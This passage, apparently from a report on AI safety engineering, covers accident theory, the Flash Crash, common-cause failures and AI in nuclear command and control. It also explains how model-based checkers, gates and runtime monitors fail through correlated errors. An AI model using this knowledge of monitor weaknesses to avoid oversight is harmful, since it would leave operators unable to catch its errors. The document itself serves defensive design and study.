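| Agent advises, with the original model | 120 | 12 | 0.24 |

Changing the agent's role reduces accidents much more here than improving the model does. To get down to 0.24 accidents a year with an agent that acts alone, the company would need a model that makes one twenty-fifth as many errors.

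The numbers are invented, and in practice the factors affect one another. An engineer who rarely sees mistakes may stop looking for them, which is one form of automation bias. If a model that made a fifth as many errors led the engineer to catch only half of them, the advisory arrangement would still have 0.24 accidents a year, so the better model would not have made it safer. The formula also counts every error separately, which is misleading when one error can set off others.

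### Tight coupling and normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such chains after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Perrow thought that two properties make a system prone to accidents (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*). The first is interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. The second is tight coupling, where parts affect one another so fast that there is little time to notice and correct an error. A reservoir between a treatment works and a town loosens the coupling, because the town still has water for a while if the works break down.

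In a system with both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before the operators understand them. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because they are inevitable in such a system, even if rare. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be extremely serious.

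Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) note in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that interactions between a system's parts can amplify a disturbance or damp it. Researchers who can predict each part, and who know how the system responds on average, may therefore still be unable to say how strongly it will respond to a particular disturbance.

Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but consider his conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, adding redundant parts. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. Some protections work without any forecast of what will go wrong. A ship's designer can provide lifeboats without first listing every possible cause of sinking.

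### The high-reliability reply

Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, and the same research group studied air traffic control and the management of a Californian power grid. The group agreed that accidents seem normal in many complex systems, but thought these organisations came close to their goal of error-free work. Researchers in this tradition attribute this to leaders who give safety the same priority as performance, front-line staff who can respond to surprises, careful learning from near misses, and plenty of redundancy.

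Dulac and colleagues object that these systems were never tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. If so, the examples support Perrow's theory. The staff also had nearly complete technical knowledge of their equipment, which is unusual for new technology. The Space Shuttle, by contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems among its roughly 4,000 most critical components. An operator of an AI agent is more like the Shuttle's engineers, since nobody fully understands how the model works.

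The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. According to Borrie's *A Limit to Safety* (2014), Sagan found that the organisations in charge of the weapons had all the characteristics of the accident-prone type. Sagan gives three reasons in a conference abstract, *Limits of safety*. Extra safety devices often produced hidden shared failures, tight coupling made one failure lead quickly to others, and the interests of the people involved interfered with learning. As an example of the third, Borrie says the US Air Force resisted adding safety devices to warheads in the 1970s because it wanted to spend the money on new weapons.

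The near-accidents Sagan uncovered don't settle whether the safeguards are adequate, because none ended in a nuclear explosion and an optimist can count each as a success. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't settle it either, because by the 3/n rule, some 80 years without a nuclear explosion in a populated area show only that the yearly chance is below about 4%, assuming conditions stayed the same. Sagan concluded that the burden of proof should lie with those who say nuclear weapons can be managed safely for ever. The same burden could fall on anyone who wants to connect an AI to a system where an error would be catastrophic.

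### The Flash Crash

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is a well-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another. American share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the crash, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited summary of their report.

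The trouble began with E-Minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were nervous about Greek debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk by 55% since the morning. At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that factored in price and time.

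High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, probably bought the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than a few thousand at a time, so they soon began selling. Their trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. The price fell 3% in four minutes. High-frequency traders then began trading contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in about the same time, and the standing offers to buy dropped to less than 1% of their morning level.

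At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not trade. Buyers returned, and the price steadied and soon began to rise, although the fund's program went on selling until about 2:51.

The market for ordinary shares had no such pause. CME Group, which owns the exchange, says shares kept falling steeply after E-Minis had stopped. Many firms' trading systems had shut themselves off after the sudden fall so that staff could check the data. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Sell orders were then matched with placeholder bids that nobody had seriously meant to trade at, and some shares sold for a penny. Others sold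 for as much as $100,000.

A separate safeguard was meant to halt the whole stock market after a very large fall, but it did not activate. The Dow Jones index was down 9.16% at its lowest point, and Schapiro (2010), then head of the SEC, told the US Senate that this was not enough to trigger it.

After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level. This let them reverse much of the financial damage, but physical damage, such as the flooding of a town, cannot be reversed in this way.

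Kirilenko and colleagues examined individual accounts' trading records and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before it. Together, the short-term traders they studied never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Somebody who had studied these traders' programs beforehand could have predicted their behaviour correctly without foreseeing the crash. Similar interactions could arise between AI agents that share a network.

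The cause remains in dispute. An earlier version of the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. Other researchers disagree about how aggressively the fund's program sold, and one study found that the market showed warning signs hours before the crash.

### When safeguards fail together

Engineers often protect a system with two safeguards, so that one still works if the other fails. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. But both may have a faulty part from the same factory, or the same technician may have adjusted both wrongly. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason.

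Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, use a simple model of this called the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that one safeguard fails and β the fraction of its failures that come from a shared cause. Then

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000. The second, for two separate failures that coincide, is less than one in a million. The safeguards therefore fail together about 100 times as often as independent ones would. A third safeguard of the same kind would barely help if the shared cause disabled all three.

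To estimate β, Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations in a Norwegian research project. They suggest a β of 12% for emergency shutdown valves and 20% for fire dampers, where the industry's handbook had used 5%. For gas and fire detectors they suggest 15% instead of 7%. The rates varied a lot between installations, but earlier calculations had probably been too optimistic. In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 145* warns that common-cause failures can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems, and gives Three Mile Island as an example.

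Identical copies of software are an extreme case of components that can fail from a common cause, because a fault in the program is present in every copy. *GURU* (2026), a design for AI agents in critical engineering work, cites operating experience from nuclear plants in which such faults were the main common-cause concern. The established defence is to use safeguards of different designs.

### A model that checks another model

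Companies often use one language model to check another, and the check only helps if the two make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim:

chance that both are wrong = pq + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

Here p and q are the models' error rates on false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and only the first term remains. If both models have an error rate of one in 1,000 and r is 0.1, the result is again about one in 10,000.

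A copy of the same model is a poor checker because it tends to repeat the model's systematic errors. If the two copies always err on the same claims, r is 1 and the second copy catches none of the first copy's errors.

A model from another supplier is somewhat better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A model grading a less accurate one tended to give too high a score, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025)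 also found that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models. When they read each model's verdict from its internal activations, the correlation between two models was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another way of reading the activations, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. A more accurate checker generally helped more than a more different one.

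That may change as models improve. At an error rate of one in 1,000, almost all joint errors would come from the correlation. Two models with r = 0.36 would both be wrong about once in 2,800 false claims, and two with r = 0.26 about once in 3,800. Either rate is hundreds of times higher than the one in a million that independence would give. (This assumes that the measured correlations would hold at such a low error rate, although the models in the study made far more errors.)

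Adding more checkers soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. With an average correlation of 0.391, the number of independent votes that the panel was worth was

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

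Adding more similar models to the panel would never raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, barely more often than its best member. Independent judges with the same abilities would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The test included sentences on which people disagree, so the models might do better on questions with clearer answers.

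Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But this check can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right.

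### Limits on what the AI can do

The simplest barrier that does not rely on a second model's judgement is a hard limit on the AI's authority. The company can give the agent an account that can read pump data but not send commands, or have ordinary code enforce a pressure limit whatever the agent requests.

A limit fails if it is too loose, as the market-wide safeguard was in the Flash Crash, or if it applies to the wrong quantity. The fund's selling program had a limit on its share of trading but none on price. Permitted actions can also do damage in combination. For example, each movement of a valve may be harmless, but shutting it suddenly at full flow sends a pressure surge through the pipes.

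Limits are harder to write when harm depends on context. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that checks the changes AI agents propose to computer infrastructure before those changes take effect. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but its assessment of whether a change makes sense is probabilistic.

### A simple controller that takes over

Runtime assurance lets an AI run a machine only while the machine is in a safe condition. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes as having three parts. A high-performance controller, here the AI, does the normal work without any guarantee of safety. A safe controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. A monitor decides when to switch between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026)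 describes the purpose as limiting the AI's authority rather than making the AI fully verifiable.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while it can still prevent an accident. Suppose an AI controls the water entering a tank, and the level can rise by 10 centimetres a minute. The monitor reads the level once a minute, and the safe controller needs two minutes to close the inlet. In the worst case, the level passes the switching point just after a reading and keeps rising for three minutes. The switching point therefore has to be at least 30 centimetres below the top, and the AI can't use the part of the tank above it. A faster valve or more frequent readings would give the AI more room.

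This works only if engineers can define a safe condition, measure it and bring the system back to it. They can do this for a tank, but not for an AI adviser that interprets an ambiguous radar signal, because no simple, verified program can determine the right interpretation. The monitor may also depend on the same faulty sensor as the AI.

Switching to a safe controller also has drawbacks. Verified controllers are usually cautious. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) explain that what the AI may do is limited by the range over which engineers can prove the safe controller works. A related method, which corrects the AI's commands continuously, can make a machine switch rapidly back and forth. Jäger and colleagues' system chooses among several safe controllers according to the situation,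 which gives the AI more freedom. In tests with mobile robots following a path, the system stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

### Separate safety systems

An oil platform also has emergency shutdown systems that act regardless of what the main control system does. Norwegian regulations require "sufficient independence" between such barriers, so that one event can't disable several of them. For an AI agent in a water plant, this might mean a mechanical relief valve that opens at a certain pressure, or a shutdown switch with its own sensor, wiring and power supply. The agent should not be able to change the settings.

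Physical separation does not remove every shared cause of failure. Hauge and colleagues point out that electronic safety systems may still share design principles, surroundings and maintenance procedures. If the agent also schedules the relief valve's maintenance, a scheduling error could disable the valve even if the agent has no connection to its controls. Separate devices can also cause accidents, as the one in the Fermi reactor did.

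### Delays

A delay loosens coupling by giving people or other systems time to respond. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause in trading was enough for traders' computers to reset. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause worked well, but might be too short if important news were moving the market. A person who has to understand an unfamiliar problem may need an hour.

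The delay also has to apply to everything that can spread the error, since shares kept falling after E-Minis had stopped. But waiting may itself do harm. If a pipe has burst, a rule that delays every valve command by ten minutes lets the water run ten minutes longer.

### Frozen versions and staged introduction

Freezing the approved version of an AI until a new one has passed its tests keeps earlier results relevant, but it also keeps known faults in place. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) discusses reducing this conflict by resting the safety argument entirely on a gate that inspects the AI's actions, so that the operator could replace the AI without repeating the argument. However, the paper finds that a common way of certifying such gates violates the conditions this requires. An operator therefore has to check whether the gate's guarantee depends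 on how the old model behaved.

New versions can also start with little authority. The water company might first let the agent make recommendations that nobody follows, then let it advise engineers, then let it control one small pumping station. Engineers originally proposed the Simplex architecture so that they could test new controllers on real equipment with a safe one ready to take over.

Each stage provides limited evidence. If an agent handles 3,000 requests at one station without a serious error, it could still, by the 3/n rule, make as many as 20 serious errors a month once it handles 20,000 requests a month. Success at one stage may also create pressure to move to the next.

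### The written safety case

A safety case, or assurance case, is a structured argument that a system meets explicit safety claims. The overall claim might be that the agent cannot cause a burst main. To support it, the company would claim that ordinary code blocks dangerous pressures, that the pressure sensor is accurate enough, and that the relief valve will open if both fail. It would then give evidence for each of these claims, such as a proof for the code, calibration records for the sensor and test results for the valve.

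As Sagan wanted for nuclear weapons, this makes the people who want to run the system show that it is safe. It also reveals which claims depend on predicting the AI. If the argument for a claim holds even when the agent sends the worst possible commands, the company doesn't have to forecast the agent's behaviour. The argument for an adviser that influences a president's decision almost certainly needs such a forecast.

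A safety case can be properly formatted and still leave out a hazard that nobody thought of, or treat two barriers as independent when the same contractor maintains both. The people who write it usually want approval, so someone else needs to look for gaps. The safety case also goes out of date when the company changes the model, the equipment or the agent's role.

### What barriers cost

Developers and operators can reasonably object that barriers make AI slower and less useful. Suppose a check catches 90% of the agent's 120 errors a year but also blocks 5% of its 11,880 correct actions. It would stop 108 errors and 594 correct actions, so more than five in six interventions would be unnecessary. Engineers who keep seeing false alarms may start to override the check without looking at what it blocked. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes earlier work on reducing unnecessary switches to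 the safe controller by giving the complex controller some information from the safe one.

Blocking an AI can also cause accidents. For example, a check that stops an agent from correctly closing a valve can cause a flood. Any assessment of a restriction should therefore consider what would happen without the AI. If tired engineers make more serious errors than the agent would, a restriction that leaves the work to them may increase the number of accidents.

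Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that people build complex, tightly coupled systems because they often do more and work more efficiently. They think simpler, more loosely coupled designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but that deciding how much risk to accept for the extra performance is a moral and political question as well as a technical one. The water company can often accept a slower agent because most repairs can wait for an engineer. Accepting a slower system is much harder when leaders have only minutes to decide whether a missile warning is real.

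## AI in nuclear warning and command

A missile launched from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. The United States keeps the option to launch on warning, which means the president could fire land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, notes that this option may leave only minutes to decide, although in other crises leaders would have days or weeks. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, describes the use of a nuclear weapon as the last step of a process that draws on many connected systems, and AI could be added to any of them.

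### From sensor to launch

American doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the president's authority over nuclear operations, from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is the means of exercising that authority. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, according to Shanahan. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) counts more than 200 programmes in the whole network.

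If Russia launched long-range missiles, the American response would run roughly as follows.

| Step | What happens | Approximate time after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines | 1 minute |
| Warning | Officers judge whether the signal is real, first from satellites and later from ground radars | 2 to 15 minutes |
| Conference | Commanders call the president, describe the attack and set out the options | From about 5 minutes |
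| Decision | The president chooses an option or decides to wait | By about 20 minutes |
| Order | Military staff confirm the president's identity and send a coded message to the forces | 2 or 3 minutes more |
| Launch | Crews check the message and fire the land-based missiles | A few minutes more |

The president would probably have less than ten minutes to hear the options and choose one. An attack from nearby submarines might not leave time for the whole sequence. But the president does not have to launch on warning, because American missile submarines at sea would very probably survive an attack and could retaliate later.

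### Eight uses and how far they have got

The Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 roundtable identified eight uses for AI in nuclear systems. Five correspond to the functions of command and control in American doctrine. The other three are research, communications and maintenance.

| Use | Steps it affects | What AI might do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | None directly | Simulate explosions and the ageing of warheads | Proposed |
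| Situation monitoring | Sensor, warning | Combine satellite, radar and intelligence data | In use, mostly as older rule-based software |
| Decision-making | Conference, decision | Support the conference and advise the president | Proposed |
| Planning | Conference | Draft and check war plans and target lists | Partly in use, through software that sorts satellite images |
| Communications | All, especially the order | Route messages around damaged links | Proposed, with work under way on AI for cybersecurity |
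| Diagnostics and maintenance | All, indirectly | Predict equipment faults | Proposed |
| Force management | Launch, indirectly | Help with training, supplies and deployment | Proposed |
| Force direction | Order, launch | Anything from handling messages to launching by itself | Message handling proposed, launch by AI only feared |

Sources disagree about how much AI is already in nuclear systems. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists reported that AI was already part of early warning and signal processing. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Much of the disagreement may be about what counts as AI. The Federation counts programs that follow written rules as AI, such as those that combine data from several command centres for early warning. The Federation thought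 the United States was probably exploring trained models as well, but could not tell whether the country was considering generative AI.

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that the Pentagon's nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They add that progress continues, for example in AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Old equipment also slows adoption. In 2025, much of the American system was not modern enough to run AI in operations, so designers still had time to decide where to allow it.

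AI can still influence nuclear decisions even when nuclear uses are a low priority. The Pentagon is equipping intelligence analysts with AI, and these analysts also inform the people who would advise a president in a nuclear crisis.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly, found that none had detected a missile, and dismissed the alarm after about six minutes. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

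On 3 June 1980, American displays again showed incoming missiles, but the numbers kept changing and differed between command posts. A faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar was replacing zeros with twos in the missile count. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The fault caused another alarm three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, did not think the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and ground radars showed nothing. He reported the warning as a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) point out in *Out of the Loop* that Soviet leaders might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had reported it as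 real.

In both American cases, officers could compare the display with sensors that did not depend on the faulty computer. They would lose this check if a single AI combined the satellite and radar data and showed them only its conclusion. A fault in the AI could also distort both sources at once, which is a common-cause failure. Officers would still need a way to read each sensor without the AI. Petrov also relied on an idea of what a real attack would look like, which a model can't learn from examples because there have been none.

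### Why most alarms would still be false

When attacks are very rare, almost all of a warning system's alarms can be false. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day is one in ten million, or about one attack every 27,000 years. The system detects every attack but also gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days on average. Over ten million days, it would give an average of one true alarm and 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 10,000 would be real.

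If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, there would be 100 of them in ten million days, and still only about one alarm in 100 would be real.

Officers would then face a false alarm about once in 274 years instead of once in less than three, but this improvement would be hard to verify. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 300,000 days without a false alarm, or more than 800 years, to show with 95% confidence that the system was that good. They could replay old sensor data much faster, but the recordings would not include conditions that nobody had yet encountered, such as the angle of sunlight that misled the Soviet satellite.

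The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm.

| Chance of attack that day | Chance that an alarm is real, one false alarm in 1,000 days | Chance that an alarm is real, one false alarm in 100,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 | 99 in 100 |

An alarm in a severe crisis is therefore much more likely to be real than one on a quiet night. But nobody can measure the figures in the first column, and frightened leaders may overestimate them. Leaders may also count the same evidence twice. Austin Long, in the background paper for the 2026 roundtable, suggests that AI could quickly add intelligence on a rival's nuclear readiness to its assessment. The president might then become more confident because the rival's forces are on alert, when the AI's assessment has already taken the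 alert into account.

A second sensor may help more than a better first one. Suppose a separate radar confirms only one in 1,000 false satellite alarms. When both sensors report an attack, they are right about one time in 11, even at the lowest chance of attack in the table. If the sensors share something that makes the radar confirm one false alarm in ten, they are right only about one time in 1,000.

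### The case for using AI

The existing system makes errors too, and American early warning already relies heavily on automation. Long thinks that AI could assess an attack faster by comparing sensor data with records of earlier missile launches, and that the risk of a false alarm from AI is probably modest compared with the present risk. He gives no figures for either risk. Schwartz and Horowitz describe the argument that AI could reduce both missed attacks and false alarms because it can process far more data than people can in a short time. If rivals expected the system to detect every attack, they would have less reason to try a surprise attack.

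Communications may be a better candidate. American orders travel to nuclear forces by landline and several kinds of radio, and an attack could cut some of these links. An AI could look for routes that still work. This is an acting role, but the software would only carry an order that a person had given, and the receiving crew could still check the code. (Engineers developed early forms of packet switching, the method by which the internet moves data, for this sort of damaged network.)

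AI could also prevent ordinary mistakes. In 2007, a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country without knowing the warheads were live. Long thinks AI in logistics and maintenance might help avoid such errors at little risk. He also believes image-sorting software may reduce the risk of mistakes such as the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. More ambitiously, an AI could reassign targets during a war, for example when a missile fails at launch, which might let a country keep fewer weapons. Long considers this one of the riskier uses, even if a president had to authorise it first.

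Some uses of AI that benefit one country may endanger others. Shanahan warns that if an AI could reliably find a country's submarines and mobile launchers, that country would doubt that it could retaliate after an attack. In a crisis, it might then fire first for fear of losing its weapons. An AI that combines many sources of data also gives hackers more places to insert false information.

AI also has to work better than alternatives that do not use it. The Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop noted that changes in doctrine could also give leaders more time, a benefit that advocates of AI often cite. For example, giving up launch on warning would provide far more time than a faster computer could.

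### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

The usual safeguard is a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* cites a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a person must select and authorise the weapon's targets. When a person is only "on the loop", the machine acts unless that person stops it. Petrov's example shows that a person in the loop can prevent a disaster, but he had little confidence in the new satellite system, and an officer who trusted it might have passed on the warning.

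Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubts. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their own.

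Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate amount, and 16% among those with the most. They conclude that people with a little knowledge are the most likely to rely on AI too much. However, few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly. The rates also include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the influence of the advice and not automation bias alone.

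Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compared them with 702 people from the first study who were about the same age and had been to university. Of all trials with an AI on the easier aircraft, whether its advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public followed it, after adjusting for differences such as performance in practice.

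They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include those in which people had already answered correctly and had nothing to change, so it probably overstates the groups' distrust of AI.

The results for cadets are encouraging but do not show that training caused the difference between the two groups. The groups took the test three years apart, and the cadets were better at recognising aircraft from the start. A quiz about aircraft is very different from a nuclear alert. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has given no alarm.

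Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. The hypothetical warning system with one false alarm in 274 years would be always highly accurate, and its operators would never have seen it fail.

Accidents have involved both too much trust in automated systems and too little. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, partly because an automated aid misidentified the aircraft and crews were used to following the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified it as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

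Shorter decision times make errors harder to catch. Participants in the Federation's 2025 workshop feared that fast AI analysis would encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict, leaving less time than before, although assessing a warning three minutes sooner could in principle give the president three more minutes to think. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. One speaker at the 2026 roundtable defended slow communication between governments because it gives both sides a chance to calm down.

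A president with full control of the launch order can also still depend on AI for information. Intelligence staff might use a language model to summarise reports on a rival's troop movements. Another team might use that summary in its own assessment, and the president's advisers might then recommend an option based on that assessment without knowing that AI had contributed to it. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options.

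The Soviet Union had similar trouble with VRYAN, a much simpler computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that Soviet officials mostly gave it data that confirmed their belief in American aggression, which biased its results. Although people were in the loop throughout, the program contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during NATO's Able Archer exercise.

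### Automated retaliation

Perimetr, the semi-automated Soviet command system, could transfer launch authority rather than only advise leaders. Once somebody had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to act for a launch to happen.

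A system that will retaliate even if the leader dies can make that leader less anxious to launch on warning. It might appeal most to a government that does not trust its generals or has no clear line of succession. Long imagines a leader who, instead of naming a successor, commissions an AI that imitates the leader's nuclear decisions. In the United States, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin called in 2019 for an automated response system based on AI. They argued that new weapons such as hypersonic missiles leave too little time for a human response.

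Automation might also make a threat more believable. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction, but an automated system might carry it out anyway.

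Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In the first version, the threat was ambiguous. In the others, Putin explicitly threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning. Depending on the version, either Putin would give the order or an AI would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft.

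In the first experiment, with 800 members of the public, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the ambiguous threat, and 56% thought so when the threat was explicit. Automation raised the average estimate of that chance by about 12 percentage points. It also raised the share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line from 10.9% to 20%.

The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. The third used the same wording with 117 members of Parliament.

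| Average answer from members of Parliament | Ambiguous threat | Explicit, Putin decides | Explicit, AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia would use one by accident | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation barely changed the politicians' estimate of the chance that Russia would carry out the threat, but it made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

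Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, summarise the study as showing that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. Among the members of Parliament, the study found only the greater willingness to back down. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this to its enemies, who could not inspect the software and might suspect a hidden override.

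Schwartz and Horowitz fear that some government may be tempted by automated launch, which they do not recommend. The Russian AI in their experiment would be even more dangerous than Perimetr because it would fire as soon as it detected missiles or aircraft, whereas Perimetr waited for an explosion. A false alarm like the one in 1983 would therefore be enough to start a nuclear war.

### What governments have promised

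No nuclear-armed state has announced that it will let AI decide on a launch. The Arms Control Association lists seven that have affirmed some form of human control. Israel and North Korea, the other two nuclear-armed states, are not on its list.

| State | Recent statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report to a nuclear treaty conference, May 2026 | Informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
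| France | Report to the same conference, citing a pledge from August 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | The same pledge, made jointly with France and the United States | The same |
| Russia | Report to the 2026 conference | A decisive role for human judgement, with oversight by the top leadership |
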